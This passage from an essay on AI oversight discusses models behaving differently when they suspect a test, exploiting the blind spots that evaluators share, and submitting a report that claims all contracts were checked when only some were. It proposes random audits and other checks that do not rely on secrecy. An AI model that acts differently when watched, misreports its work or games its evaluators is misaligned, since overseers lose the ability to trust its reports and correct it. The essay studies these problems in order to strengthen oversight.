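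Repeated runs are especially useful for studying rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something harmful in 2% of runs when nothing suggests a test and in 0.5% of runs when something does. An overseer who watched one run of each kind would have a 97.5% chance of seeing no harm. With 2,000 runs of each kind, the overseer would expect about 40 harmful runs without the hint and 10 with it, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Comparisons like this could provide the information about direction and size that Cheema finds missing.

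Training can draw on repeated evidence from many evaluators' ratings, so a model can learn which mistakes evaluators tend to make even without information about any one of them. In the studies that simulated particular people, AI systems also tended to be better at predicting averages than individuals. A system is therefore likely to have a good model of a typical evaluator well before it has a good model of a specific one. If so, the blind spots that overseers share are a bigger concern than whether they can conceal their private thoughts.

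Their better access has limits too. Someone has to interpret the readings of a model's internal activity, much as Putnam's scientists had to interpret brain waves, and Anthropic used another AI system to score them. A rerun can also differ from the original in ways the model notices. Written reasoning is easier to read than internal activity, but the invalid justifications in the July incident show that it can be a poor guide to why a model acted. AISI expects oversight to matter more as AI systems take on longer tasks with less supervision, which also gives overseers more to examine.

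An overseer who has these tools but never uses them may not predict the system much better than an ordinary user with only a conversation to go on.

### Oversight that doesn't rely on secrecy

If an AI system may be able to infer what its overseers think, the safest oversight methods are those that work even when it does. Cryptographers follow a similar rule that a cipher should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. Applied to oversight, this means relying less on overseers' impressions and more on evidence that doesn't depend on those impressions.

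Random checks are a simple example. Suppose the evaluator of the contract reports announces that she will choose five of the 20 rows at random, compare each with the contract itself and give the report no points if any of them lacks a real check behind it. In the report that looks finished, eight rows have nothing behind them. The probability that all five of her choices miss those rows is:

(12/20) × (11/19) × (10/18) × (9/17) × (8/16) ≈ 0.05

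The report that looks finished would therefore earn an average of about 1 point instead of 20, while the finished report would still earn at least 15. Because she chooses the rows at random, the system couldn't predict them even with an accurate model of her rule, her habits and her opinion of its work, so she doesn't have to hide anything about herself.

Small omissions are harder to catch. If only one row had no work behind it, checking five rows at random would find it a quarter of the time. Over ten such reports, however, she would have a 94% chance of catching at least one. The method also depends on her being able to recognise a proper check. If the work is too hard for her to judge, looking at more of it won't help much. Lang and Forré mention that developers could instead collect feedback only on work that people can judge correctly and hope that the model applies what it learns to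 harder cases.

Other methods also make oversight less dependent on any one person's beliefs. Software can test whether a program works, and a proof checker can confirm each step of a mathematical argument, however convincing the explanation is. Limits on which files and accounts a system can use apply whether or not its overseer has noticed a problem. Several overseers can reach their conclusions separately, from different evidence, before they talk to each other or to the system. This protects against one person's mistake but not against a weakness they all share.

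The persuasion experiments suggest that the form of a conversation also matters. Limiting the length and speed of AI's messages removed its lead over the coached debaters, though AI still changed people's minds about as much as they did. Overseers can ask for short answers, take their time and check important claims elsewhere before deciding. Nobody has tested whether limits on length and speed improve overseers' decisions.

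Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count harmful behaviour in tests as important evidence of a problem, even when the model writes in its reasoning that it is in a simulation. Otherwise, evaluators could excuse almost anything a model did in a test because of its belief about its situation, which may be wrong.

### What people could gain

The ability to model people also makes AI systems more useful. The developers needed only four scores to learn what kind of stories Alice likes because they knew how she would see each one. The ThoughtTrace study found that unspoken reactions can also help developers train better chatbots. Someone who asks for help with a form may not know which detail matters, and a system that can tell what they have misunderstood will help them more than one that answers only their question.

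The same ability could help overseers. If a system predicts that its evaluator will think it checked all 20 contracts, it could begin its report by saying that it checked only 12. Whether it does so depends on what its training rewarded. Training would discourage this disclosure if the evaluator based scores only on her first impression. Random checks would encourage it, especially if she gave credit for the contracts the system really had checked.

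Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, expects larger benefits for politics. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman argues that AI could be more transparent than people, because people could examine how a system works and verify it to one another. Shulman also thinks AI could help the public tell whether politicians are lying, and help governments work out what other states and their leaders intend.

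Shulman's main example is the COVID-19 pandemic. Local officials can have reasons to play down bad news, and their superiors may not be able to tell when they do. An AI adviser that had read the reports and other data could estimate how serious the outbreak was, and local officials could point to its advice to protect themselves from blame. Superiors could then rely more on evidence about the outbreak and less on judging each official's sincerity. That is an advantage because no lie detector in the studies described earlier is accurate enough to show whether a person in power is being honest.

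People would still need grounds for trusting the adviser. Shulman gives the example of someone who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and receives a recommendation that favours the company. A system that could predict what a minister finds convincing would need particularly thorough checks, because the minister's confidence in its advice would be weak evidence that the advice was sound.
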